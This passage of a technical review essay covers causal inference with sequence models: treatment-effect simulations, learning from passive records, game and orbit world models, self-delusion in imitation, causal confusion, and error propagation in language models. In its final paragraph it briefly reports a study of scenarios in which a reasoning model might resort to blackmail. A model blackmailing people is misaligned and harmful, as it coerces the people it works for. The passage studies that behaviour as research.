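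Scores also depend heavily on how researchers set up the simulation. RMSN had a five-step error of 1.14% in Lim and colleagues' test and 4.37% in Bica and colleagues' test, although both used the same tumour model. A ranking from one of these tests may not carry over to another disease or hospital.

Li and colleagues defend simulation by pointing out that real data include only the outcomes of treatments patients received, so predictions about other treatments can't be checked. This is a good reason to use simulators to test whether a method can correct for recorded confounders. But it also means that the published errors can't be used to judge whether a hospital has recorded the confounders that matter.

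We can't determine that from the records either. If the state L in the two-step example were a doctor's impression at the bedside that never entered the chart, all four methods would return the misleading 44% and 23%. As with the sluice gates, the records alone would narrow the true risks only to overlapping ranges of 19% to 77% with late treatment and 14% to 56% without it. Schulam and Saria state that their assumptions are not statistically testable. Conclusions drawn from real data depend on such assumptions too. *Transformer-Based Spatial-Temporal Counterfactual Outcomes Estimation* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2025) uses a transformer with weighting and reports that longer and more intense conflicts caused more forest loss in Colombia. That causal reading depends on there being no unrecorded cause of both conflict and deforestation.

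Treatment-effect researchers can reply that people often know how doctors make decisions. If doctors follow a written protocol that ties treatment to values in the chart, a hidden common cause is unlikely. But a strict protocol undermines support. If every patient in the bad state got late treatment, a network could not learn the 70% risk without it, because the records would contain no such patients who went without. Recording more about each patient also weakens support, because fewer patients with comparable histories will have received different treatments. The argument is therefore strongest when the chart contains everything that doctors respond to, and they still treat similar patients differently for reasons unrelated to how those patients will fare.

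## The argument that predicting passive records can teach a causal model

Treatment-effect researchers decide in advance which variable is the treatment and how to turn a network's predictions into an effect estimate. Others argue that researchers may not need to specify as much. If a network learns to predict a rich enough record, it may also learn how the systems in the record respond to interventions, because that information helps predict what comes next. Whether this can work depends heavily on what the record contains.

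### Reading about other people's experiments

A learner is passive if it does not influence what goes into its training data. Data are observational if nobody set the variables for the purpose of the study. Passive learners are often trained on observational data, but they can also be trained on the results of other people's experiments.

Suppose that the reservoir's operators spend a few hundred evenings setting the gates by coin toss, and mark those entries "test" in the log. Floods follow "test, open" on 20% of evenings and "test, closed" on 40%. A sequence model trained on the whole log will learn these rates alongside the 28% and 24% for ordinary evenings. The model only predicts the next entry and never sets a gate, but two of its predictions correctly answer causal questions. This doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem, which concerns what observational data alone can't determine,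 because the test entries record experiments. Experimental data can also leave observational rates undetermined, as *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows with a different example. Here, the 28% can't be worked out from the test evenings alone, because it depends on when the operators choose to open the gates.

A model that learns passively from text isn't limited to observational data, because text describes many interventions. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, quote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which Alice drinks from a bottle, shrinks, and then reasons about what eating a cake would do. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for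 someone who only reads it. Critics of language models often overlook this. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026), for instance, argues that these models capture observational correlations because they learn from passive, static text.

So a passive learner can memorise the results of experiments, but it is less obvious that it can learn anything about a system when it has not read about experiments on that system.

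### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues trained a transformer to imitate an expert experimenter. Each episode presents a new system of five variables with its own causal graph, causal strengths and noise. The expert first sets each variable once, to 4 or −4, and observes the effect on the others. A cue then indicates which variable to maximize, and the expert chooses the best intervention. The transformer learns only to predict the expert's actions from recordings of these episodes, and never acts during training.

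In all the recordings, D had no direct or indirect influence on E. In the test, the network had to raise E by choosing its own actions in new systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It came close to the best possible reward. A network that had memorised which variables tend to matter for E would have ignored D, so the success depended on the experiments the network carried out during the test.

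Rules of thumb could also earn some reward. One rule picks the variable whose change moved E the most, and reverses the sign if E fell. It can fail because the simulated systems shrink negative values to a fifth of their size. Suppose E is 0.8 × A + 1.5 × D before this shrinking. Setting A to 4 raises E from 0 to 3.2, while setting D to −4 lowers it only to −1.2. The rule therefore picks A, although setting D to 4 would raise E to 6. The network's choices matched the best ones significantly more often than they matched this rule or three others, two of which relied on correlations.

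In further tests by Lampinen and colleagues, networks did much worse if they had no chance to experiment, or if they could only watch the system run undisturbed. The network also generalized less well when trained on 428 different graph structures instead of the 1,277 in the main experiment, and with 195 it overfitted badly. But a network trained only on linear systems still earned over 75% of the best possible reward on nonlinear ones.

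In a harder task, the network earns a reward for picking an object that is unique in colour, shape or texture, but only one of these properties counts in each episode, and the network can alter objects to find out which. The training data included short verbal explanations of the results, and networks that didn't learn to predict them did much worse. In a related test without experiments, the rewarded object in the training data was always unique in all three ways, so the rewards could not show which property counted. Networks trained to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those trained on texture explanations chose by texture. The explanations supplied an assumption that the rest of the data could not justify, much as a causal graph does. But the networks followed whichever explanations they had learned, so the causal knowledge came from whoever wrote the explanations.

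Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They showed it four written example games in which one of the same two properties always mattered. In a new game, Chinchilla could discover by experiment that a third property mattered, but only when the example games included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

All these learners acquired a procedure for investigating a system. At the reservoir, such a network might plan a good trial of the gates and act sensibly on the result. But if it had only a log that omitted the storm forecast, and was not allowed to operate the gates, it would have no advantage over any other model.

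### Counterfactual answers without experiments

Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested a stronger ability, because their network couldn't run experiments. They used systems of four variables, in which each variable is the sum of a constant, contributions from earlier variables, and a little noise. Each system has ten coefficients, each equal to −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible systems. An arbitrary four-letter code identifies each one.

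A 12-layer transformer learned to predict the next symbol in two kinds of text about these systems. DATA strings list values sampled after interventions on up to two of the variables. INFERENCE strings give one or two observed values and up to two interventions, followed by the correct counterfactual answer for each variable. These answers come from noise abduction, as with the linear equation y = βx + u.

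For 1,000 systems, the training text contained only DATA strings. To answer a counterfactual question about one of them, the network had to estimate the coefficients from noisy samples and apply an inference method that appeared only in text about other systems. Its average error in the predicted means was 0.016 for these 1,000 systems and 0.017 for the rest, although the text gives values to only one decimal place. Always guessing the average would give an error of 2.2. Memorisation can't explain this result, because the training text contained no counterfactual answers about these systems.

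Butkus and Kriegeskorte then looked for the coefficients inside the network. After the network processes a system's code, each layer holds 512 numbers. For each layer and each coefficient, they trained a linear decoder to predict from weighted sums of these numbers whether the coefficient is −1, 0 or 1. They trained the decoders on 57,049 systems and tested them on 1,000 others. Random guesses would be right a third of the time. In the seventh layer, the decoders' accuracy ranged from 45% to 100% depending on the coefficient, far below the accuracy of the network's answers.

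A network may also contain information that it doesn't use. To check this, Butkus and Kriegeskorte took a system in which V₁ has no effect on V₂ and adjusted the numbers in the network's third layer until the decoded coefficient changed from 0 to 1. When the network finished its answer, its predictions matched the correct ones for a system in which V₁ does affect V₂. This is much better evidence than decoding alone that the network uses the information, but they show the result for only one query, and the decoder was right only 40% of the time on new systems.

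The hierarchy theorem does not rule out any of this. The DATA strings include interventions, which are enough to determine the coefficients. Interventions are not normally enough to determine counterfactuals, but here they are, because the INFERENCE strings about the other 58,049 systems show that noise is always additive. If the noise had entered one of the 1,000 systems in a different way that left its DATA strings unchanged, the network would have given the same counterfactual answers, and they would have been wrong.

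### Othello and chess

Butkus and Kriegeskorte designed their text to teach causal inference. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) looked for causal structure in two networks trained on ordinary game records. One network learned from about 132,000 games of Othello and the other from about 2.9 million games of chess. Neither had any information about the board or the rules. The players in the records were trying to win, but the test games consisted of random legal moves.

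On these random games, the Othello network proposed a legal next move 95% of the time on average, and 88% of the time after 15 moves. This is some evidence for the optimists, because replacing the players' choices with random ones is an intervention on every move, like setting the gates by coin toss, and most of what the network had learned about legal moves still held. But board games are a favourable case. The legal moves depend only on earlier moves, all of which are recorded, so there is no hidden influence like the storm forecast.

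Rohekar and colleagues also derived a causal graph for each game from the network's last attention layer. They interpret the attention from one move to an earlier one as the earlier move's total influence on the later one in a linear structural causal model. They use these influences to calculate how the moves correlate, then test which moves are independent given others and draw the graph that fits. In one Othello game, the graph shows the first move as the only cause of the third, which was legal only because the first had flipped a particular disc. A confidence score measures how clearly the tests separate dependent moves from independent ones.

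The networks proposed legal moves more often when this score was high. With the full set of tests, the difference in score between legal and illegal proposals was statistically significant for games of 15 to 22 moves. With the raw attention weights alone, it was significant only at 20 moves. An easy position could produce both a high score and a legal move, so a second experiment is more informative. Rohekar and colleagues switched off some of the attention heads, which are units that compute attention in parallel. Removing heads with low scores did less damage than removing heads with high scores.

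This shows that the network relies on heads with a clear pattern of dependence between moves, but not that it could predict how a game would have gone after a different move. Rohekar and colleagues place what each attention layer captures on the first level of Pearl's hierarchy, association. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports a related finding for 45 tiny transformers trained on next-token prediction. The transformers' predictions respected the independences in the true causal graph, even in contexts held out of training, but those independences are also facts about association.

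Rohekar and colleagues suggest that training on prediction might produce a causal model because such a model may be more compact than a collection of surface statistics, and training may therefore be more likely to produce it. Planetary orbits are a good test of this idea because one short equation governs them.

### Good orbits, bad forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on planetary positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers tested whether the transformer had learned anything like this law by training it a little further on a sample of correct forces and having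 it predict others.

The predicted forces were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit data was run on the predictions for five samples of solar systems, and it found a different wrong formula for each. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar known cases. The same search, run on that method's predictions, found Newton's law in all five samples.

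The comparison is not quite fair, because the orbits may not have contained enough information to calculate the force. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but the planet is also harder to move in the same proportion. Its mass therefore barely affects its orbit, and no model could calculate the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two correct forces from each test system in the extra training, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal both masses. The resulting formula, m₁/exp(r), was also wrong. Three language models from 2025 did badly on a similar task, but they are now well out of date, and their instructions didn't identify the numbers as forces.

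The same paper suggests why accurate prediction can leave gaps in what a model learns. Vafa and colleagues trained recurrent networks, transformers and other sequence models on Othello, and all of them proposed legal moves more than 99% of the time. When they trained a network further to output the board, the board was often wrong but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. Predicting legal moves does not require a network to distinguish between boards that allow the same moves.

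In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure on orbits to the data format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours and did so imperfectly. Liu and colleagues instead used plain coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training, which kept long rollouts stable.

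With the last 100 positions as input, the network still did not converge on Newton's law. Its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only the last two positions as input, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

A transformer can therefore learn about forces from orbits, without data from experiments. But it did so only because researchers who already knew Newton's law limited its memory to the two positions the law requires. Their simulations also gave every star the same mass. If masses differ, as in Vafa and colleagues' data, two positions are not enough to determine how strongly a star pulls.

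The network that fitted ellipses also gave the more accurate forecasts, which is a problem for the compactness argument. Training for prediction will favour the ellipse, which is harmless as long as nothing disturbs the planet. If the planet were pushed, a network that worked from forces would need only two new positions to forecast the new orbit, while one that fitted an ellipse to 100 positions would keep using positions from before the push. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

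### When better prediction gives worse causal answers

In the orbit example, the causal model and its rival make similar predictions. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) describes a case in which the best prediction is the wrong causal answer. The transformers read the values of variables from a fixed causal graph. Each value depends on the variable's causes, except that its sign flips at random with a small probability.

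Suppose the causes of a variable q give it the value 1, but its sign flips one time in ten. A prediction from the causes alone should be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Now suppose the text has already listed an effect of q, which copies q's value but also flips one time in ten, and this effect is −1. Either q flipped or the effect did, and the two are equally likely, so the best prediction for q is 0. That is correct if the effect was only observed, but if somebody had set it to −1, q would not have changed, and the best prediction would still be 0.8.

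Arpit proves that, in this setting, the best predictor that uses effects has lower training error than the best one that ignores them, but higher error in estimating what the causes alone would produce. His trained transformers behaved the same way. Listing causes before effects in the training text didn't solve the problem, because networks trained on that order did badly when the order changed. His remedy is to add altered copies of the text, which is a way of adding interventions.

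Other results from 2026 suggest that causal knowledge is hard to find in a trained forecaster. In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) trained Mamba, a state-space model, on next-step prediction. Its weights seemed to show which series helped to predict which others, but a linear model did as well or better on all six simulated datasets. On Lorenz-96, a standard simulation with known links, the graph from Mamba's weights scored 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while two established methods scored 0.98 and 0.99. This counts against one way of reading a causal graph from a network's weights, though the network may use causal structure in a form that this method misses.

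A network that can use experimental evidence may also fail to do so. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained small language models to answer questions about do(X = x). In the 50 simulated systems used for testing, a hidden common cause makes Y tend to be low when X is high, although raising X raises Y. Each question came with four records of the system, and Xun trained a separate network for each mix of records:

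| Records supplied with the question | Correct direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four experiments on X | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| Two experiments, two observations | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |

The result in the last row is expected, given the hidden cause. In the middle row, the networks had experimental evidence but often followed the correlation anyway. A network trained on mixed records gave the correct direction in 7 of 9 systems when the observations were erased from its input, so it could use the experiments. Doubling the number of experiments without erasing the observations helped far less. This matters for language models because ordinary text routinely mixes experiments and observations.

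### Changing one object in a video

Video models also learn by prediction, from footage of people pushing, dropping and breaking things and of undisturbed scenes. Li, Xu and colleagues tested nine open models that turn a still image and a written description into a video, in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (October 2026). They used a physics simulator to build 50 scenes in which one event sets off others, such as a row of falling dominoes, and to produce the correct video for each scene.

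Their main measures compare where things move in the two videos. A score of 1 means that the moving regions coincide, and 0 means that they do not overlap. With a description of the starting scene only, the nine models averaged 0.194 for movement in the right place, but 0.043 for movement in the right place at the right time. Li, Xu and colleagues also scored the videos on questions about which events occurred and what caused them. They then described the whole chain of events to the models in advance:

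| Measure | Starting scene described | All main events described |
|---|---|---|
| Right place and time, average | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| Right place and time, Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | 0.080 | 0.131 |
| Questions about events, average | 0.193 | 0.325 |
| Questions about events, Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | 0.252 | 0.532 |

Telling the models what would happen helped them to show the right events, but much less with the motion itself.

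Li, Xu and colleagues tested causal prediction on 225 pairs of scenes that differed in one respect. In 150 pairs they had deleted, moved or resized an object, and in the other 75 they had changed an object's mass. They call the changed scenes counterfactual, but the model predicts each scene separately, without access to the other's outcome, so its forecasts are interventional. The Effect score measures whether the right movements start or stop because of the change, and the Preserve score measures whether movements that the change should not affect stay the same. Effect scores were low for all four kinds of change, and the best Preserve scores were only about 0.25 to 0.30. Some pairs of videos were almost identical although the change should have mattered, and others differed in the wrong way.

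Defenders of video models can object that the scoring is harsh, because a still image doesn't show friction or an object's exact weight. Several futures may therefore be compatible with the image, but only the simulator's version counts as correct. Timing explains part of the gap, but not most of it. When Li, Xu and colleagues allowed each video to be stretched or compressed in time, the average score with all main events described rose from 0.067 to 0.104. They made no similar allowance for position, so a domino that falls slightly to one side still counts against the model.

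A better defence is that many videos fail too early to test causal understanding. In a closer check of 90 videos, 84.4% of the first failures were inconsistent scenes or expected events that never happened. Only 15.6% were errors in the order of events, the causal path or the outcome. A model might represent the effect of a collision correctly but fail to keep the dominoes on screen long enough to show it. Its forecasts would still be unreliable, but the low scores are weak evidence about what prediction can teach. The stronger closed models might also do better. A more informative test would use only scenes where a model gets the original video right, then check whether it responds correctly when one object changes.

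## Whether feeding a model's outputs back turns them into interventions

A network that only outputs a flood risk has no input for the flood, but an autoregressive model has one because it reads its own predictions back in. A user can set the flood entry in a rollout to "no flood". This always intervenes on the network, but the resulting predictions may not match what would happen if someone kept the river from flooding.

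### When clamping gives the effect of do(Y = y)

After a user clamps Y to y, the model predicts a later variable Z using the probability it learned from the record, P(Z | past, Y = y). The user wants P(Z | past, do(Y = y)). These probabilities are equal if the recorded past contains every common cause of Y and Z. In the harvest example, nothing hidden affected both floods and harvests, so a well-trained model with "no flood" clamped would correctly predict a 10% chance of a failed harvest.

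Now suppose that storms also bring down power lines. The power fails on 40% of nights with a bad forecast and never on other nights, and floods have no influence on it. The log records the gates, the flood and the power cut, but not the forecast. On the 500 nights with closed gates, 50 had a bad forecast, so the power failed on 4% of them. But the forecast was bad on 30 of the 120 nights with a flood (25%) and on only 20 of the 380 nights without one (5%). A model trained on the log therefore predicts a 10% chance of a power cut after "flood" and a 2% chance after "no flood". A user who clamps "no flood" would conclude that sandbags halve the risk of a power cut, but the risk would stay at 4%.

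A rollout that the model generates from start to finish doesn't have this problem. With the gates closed, the model draws "flood" on 24% of simulated nights and follows it with a power cut on 10% of those nights, so floods and power cuts occur together as often as in the log. The error appears when part of the sequence comes from outside the model, such as a value set by a user or a real environment's response to the model's choices.

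### A prize, a frog and an uninformed choice

The second case matters for any program that acts by predicting what an expert would do. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, a the box that someone opens, and o what they find. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. The records come from an expert who knows θ and always opens the box with the prize, but they list only a and o.

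A sequence model trained on these records learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Both predictions are right. But suppose the model now has to choose a box itself. It picks one at random, say box 1, and the choice becomes part of its input. In the records, only an expert who knew that the prize was in box 1 would have opened it, so the model predicts

P(prize | a = 1) = P(θ = 1 | a = 1) × 1 + P(θ = 2 | a = 1) × 0 = 1

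It would have been just as certain after picking box 2. Since the random choice says nothing about where the prize is, the correct calculation keeps the original probabilities:

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) × 1 + P(θ = 2) × 0 = ½

Ortega and colleagues call the error a self-delusion. The correction follows from Bayes' rule. If an expert chose a, then the probability of θ after the action and its result is

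P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is the evidence from the expert's choice. When the model chooses without knowing θ, the probability of its choice is some number Q(a) that is the same for every θ. Putting Q(a) in place of P(a | θ) gives

P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) · Q(a) · P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) · Q(a) · P(o | θ′, a)

where the sum runs over all possible values θ′. Q(a) appears in every term and cancels, so only the prior and the result of the action remain. If the model opens box 1 and finds a frog, the corrected formula places the prize in box 2 with certainty. The uncorrected one gives zero divided by zero, because no expert in the records ever found a frog.

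The correction requires knowing the causal order. Suppose a host waits for the player to choose and then puts the prize in that box. The records would look the same, but the model would now be correct to predict that the prize is in whichever box it picks.

### Five arms

The problem remains even when the expert sometimes makes mistakes. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a bandit, a row of five slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. One arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitating model doesn't know which arm is best and has to find it over twenty pulls.

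Each pull changes the odds that the pulled arm is the best one rather than some other given arm. A reward is three times as likely from the best arm (0.75/0.25), and the absence of a reward is a third as likely. A model that treats its own pull as the expert's adds a further factor of six (0.6/0.1):

| Result of the pull | Odds multiplied by, own action as an intervention | Odds multiplied by, own action as evidence |
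|---|---|---|
| Reward | 3 | 18 |
| No reward | 1/3 | 2 |

The last entry shows the cause of the failure. One unrewarded pull should lower the probability that this arm is the best from 20% to 8%, but here the probability rises to 33%, which doubles the odds.

In one simulated run, the model that treated its actions as evidence pulled arm 3 19 times out of 20, although that arm gave a reward only five times. Over three such runs, the best arm received 0, 10 and 0 of the last ten pulls. When the model treated its actions as interventions, the best arm received 9, 8 and 8. Three runs are only an illustration, but we would expect the pattern from the arithmetic. The corrected procedure amounts to Thompson sampling, an established bandit strategy in which the model draws a guess about the best arm from the current probabilities, acts as if the guess were true, and updates on the reward.

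Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the error vanishes if there are no hidden common causes and becomes negligible if the observations contain enough information about the task. If the best arm paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, an unrewarded pull would multiply the odds that the pulled arm is best by 6/19, or about a third, even with the mistaken factor of six, so the model would abandon bad arms.

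A clue has a similar effect in the game with the boxes. Suppose a label names the right box 90% of the time, and the model has learned how often experts open the box it names. By imitating them, the model finds the prize 82% of the time but predicts a 100% success rate. If the label is right 99% of the time, the model succeeds 98% of the time, so the same prediction is nearly correct.

### Factual and counterfactual teaching

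If an expert is available during training, a model can learn the corrected probabilities without anyone writing down the formula. In the scheme that Ortega and colleagues propose, a program draws θ and shows it to the expert but not to the model. The model predicts the expert's action, then samples its own action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and training penalizes the model by −log P(expert's action), which is called counterfactual teaching. The expert's answer is used only for this penalty, and the episode continues from the model's action. For observations, the penalty is −log P(actual observation), which is called factual teaching.

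The scheme works because of the way it generates histories. For a given θ, the probability of a history is

P(θ) × (model's probabilities for its own actions) × (probabilities of the observations given θ and the actions)

The model never receives θ as input, so the middle factor is the same for every θ and cancels, as Q(a) did. Among episodes with the same history, the values of θ therefore occur in the proportions that the corrected formula gives. The expert's answers and the next observations follow those proportions, and minimizing the penalties makes the model match them. In the game with the boxes, half of the model's own choices would yield a prize, so it would learn to predict 50%. "Counterfactual" here means the action that the expert would have taken in the model's place. The scheme does not infer the noise of a past case.

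A model trained in this way learns the effects of only certain interventions. Its past actions count as set from outside but its past observations don't, so it can't predict what would follow if someone set an observation. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a value x and its intervened version do(x) as entirely different symbols. Three binary entries can form 2³ = 8 different pasts. If each entry may also be observed or set, it has four possible forms, which makes 4³ = 64 pasts, and training has to cover each separately. In the reservoir's log, the label "test" marked the same distinction.

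Language models face this problem because the same word can come from a user or from the model. In an imagined conversation from the same paper, a fast-food assistant says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it has tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when asked a second time. Sentences about a menu normally come from someone who has seen it, so a model trained only to continue text treats its own guess as if an informed author had written it, though the guess should not count as evidence.

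Recorded demonstrations alone don't allow the same training. If the expert in a recording opened box 2 and the model opens box 1, the recording can't show what the model would have found. The program also can't switch to another recording in which the expert opened box 1, because the prize was in a different place that time. A larger archive doesn't help, since the hidden θ influenced the expert's choice in every recording. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from such an archive as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden cause.

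### The brake light

Imitation can also fail when the record contains everything the expert reacted to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two identical networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. The first gets images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, so it doesn't start braking for a pedestrian.

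The brake light is an effect of braking, but because drivers usually brake for more than an instant, it also predicts braking in the next frame very well. Once the network is driving, its own actions control the light. It then needs P(brake | do(light)), the probability that the driver would brake if someone else switched the light on or off. The light would make no difference to that probability.

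To test this, the researchers added the previous action to the inputs of networks that imitated experts in two control tasks and three Atari games. In Pong, the extra input improved the network's predictions of the expert's moves but lowered its score when it played. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a video game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

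Unlike in the boxes example, the recordings here contain evidence against the brake-light rule if the camera shows the pedestrian. In the first moments of each stop, the pedestrian is visible and the light is still off. These moments are rare, so getting them wrong adds little to the network's training loss, but more of them would teach it the right rule. If the driver braked for a siren that the camera didn't record, more recordings would not help, and the light would be the best available sign of danger. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats both failures as cases of one problem by modelling the hazard as a hidden cause of the braking and the light.

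De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that uses interventions. They train one network that can imitate the expert from any subset of the inputs, then let it act with different subsets and keep the subset that yields the most reward. On the two control tasks, a few dozen episodes were enough to identify the inputs the expert had used. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) avoids interaction during training, but only by assuming from the start that the previous action is the misleading input.

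### Making a language model's outputs settable

A user who has a causal graph can impose it on a language model. Bynum and Cho (2025), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, call the result a sequence-driven structural causal model. The user also supplies a list of permitted phrases for each variable. A program goes through the variables in causal order. For each one, it gives the language model only the text of that variable's direct causes, gets the model's probability for each permitted phrase, rescales these probabilities to add up to one, and draws a phrase. To intervene on a variable, the program sets it to a chosen phrase instead of drawing one and continues as before.

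In the toy example, the weather influences whether a runner goes to the gym or runs outside, and also whether the runner's marathon time will improve. The graph has no arrow from the gym to the marathon. In an ordinary rollout, the language model would complete the sentence about the marathon with the sentence about the gym in its input, so clamping "to the gym" could change the result. In the sequence-driven version, the program leaves the gym sentence out of the input, so clamping it has no effect on the marathon. Going to the gym and improving in the marathon still correlate in the generated data, because both depend on the weather.

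Clamping has the effect of do here because the program has removed every other route by which the clamped phrase could influence the prediction. But the effect is a property of the artificial system. Bynum and Cho also used a second graph in which the weather depends on the gym and the marathon time, and the program generated data to match. In a larger example about breast cancer, they measured how a high level of the protein PD-L1 changes the probability that the model recommends a particular drug combination. The average effect was about zero with GPT-2, while the effect was always positive with Llama-3-8b. This difference is useful for auditing the two models, but not for deciding what an oncologist should prescribe.

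The procedure's main use is to create test data with known effects. In the breast cancer data generated by Llama-3-8b, a raw comparison of high and low PD-L1 explained 51% of the variation in true average effects across datasets. A standard method that adjusts for the recorded confounders explained over 99%, but this fell to 85% when Bynum and Cho hid four variables, including age and menopausal status.

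For counterfactuals, the program keeps the recorded background variables and everything else not downstream of the intervention, then redraws the downstream phrases. The redraws use fresh randomness, so this is not full noise abduction. The benchmark avoids this problem by using the log probability of a recommendation as its outcome, which requires no final draw. Bynum and Cho report that small changes in wording affect the results, so they wrote ten versions of each phrase.

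### Models trained on their own outputs

Developers train current language models on other people's text and also by reinforcement on the models' own outputs. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, argue that training a model on its own outputs removes self-delusions without requiring an expert. The training data then include the real consequences of the model's actions, as in factual teaching.

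One experiment tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five changed. A small transformer learned from experts who knew the full code. When it played, it predicted success after flipping the last switches, although it had only guessed their positions. Further training on its own games, with failures marked as failures, cut the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the real chance of success from 1.39 to 0.18. It still opened the lock about as often as before, in 17% of games, up from 16%, because the training could not reveal the five settings that changed each game.

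Douglas and colleagues also examine what happens when a user sets the final outcome to "win" and asks the model for actions that lead there. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among random players, only a third of the winners started with a diamond, because most players who started that way later chose a heart and lost. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would play the remaining cards perfectly. If it then learns repeatedly from its own winning games, the share that start with a diamond rises to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues tested only small models and simple games, and they leave full-scale language models to future work.

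Experiments with larger models give some support to the idea. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma2 models on ten-armed bandits with a history that repeated one action many times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action up to 96% of the time, regardless of its rewards, much like the deluded imitator in the five-armed bandit. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the small model's own reasoning cut the rate from 70% to 35% for histories with up to ten repetitions, but the rate stayed high for histories with more.

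Not every failure to explore comes from a self-delusion. When Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter model to apply a standard exploration formula, it identified the right arm in 87% of cases. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best arm it had already tried. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that language models with further training on bandits performed about as well as Thompson sampling, but were more likely than models without that training to stop exploring too early and fail badly.

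In another test, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had language models keep a running total over many turns and replaced their earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Self-delusion would produce this result. Mistakes in ordinary text are a sign of a careless author who will make more, and a self-deluded model would treat the inserted errors as the same kind of evidence about itself, although the experimenter put them there. Models that reason at length before they answer, which developers train to do so largely by reinforcement, did not show the effect.

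Results are less favourable on harder problems. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models by giving them wrong draft solutions and telling them to check the drafts before solving the problem again. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong draft lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 stayed at 88% and Gemini 3 Pro at 99%. On 13 problems from the following year, GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%. These models are no longer the strongest, and the problem sets are small.

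A hidden common cause can explain only part of this. The open models still did worse when the prompt explicitly labeled the draft as wrong, which should have removed the draft's value as evidence. In an arithmetic puzzle, their new solutions also resembled the wrong draft in structure, which suggests copying. Most of the drafts came from other models, but Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers repeatedly, and its accuracy fell from round to round. *Pigeonholing* (2026) likewise reports that wrong answers in a model's earlier turns can make it fail problems it would otherwise solve with confidence.

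The difference between the running totals and the competition problems fits the limit that Ortega and colleagues describe. A model can check a sum against the numbers in its context, so its own earlier answers have little influence. The text already in its context has more influence on a long proof, which is harder to check.

Clamping a reasoning model's text can also understate a step's effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) compares two ways of replacing a sentence in a model's reasoning in scenarios where the model might resort to blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from another model changed the blackmail rate very little, because the model often ignored or soon contradicted them. Replacements that the same model generated at the same point had much larger effects, and for some kinds of sentence they eliminated the blackmail. A hand-written sentence may be so unlike the model's usual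 reasoning that the model corrects it as a mistake, so researchers who clamp only such sentences could wrongly conclude that the step didn't matter.

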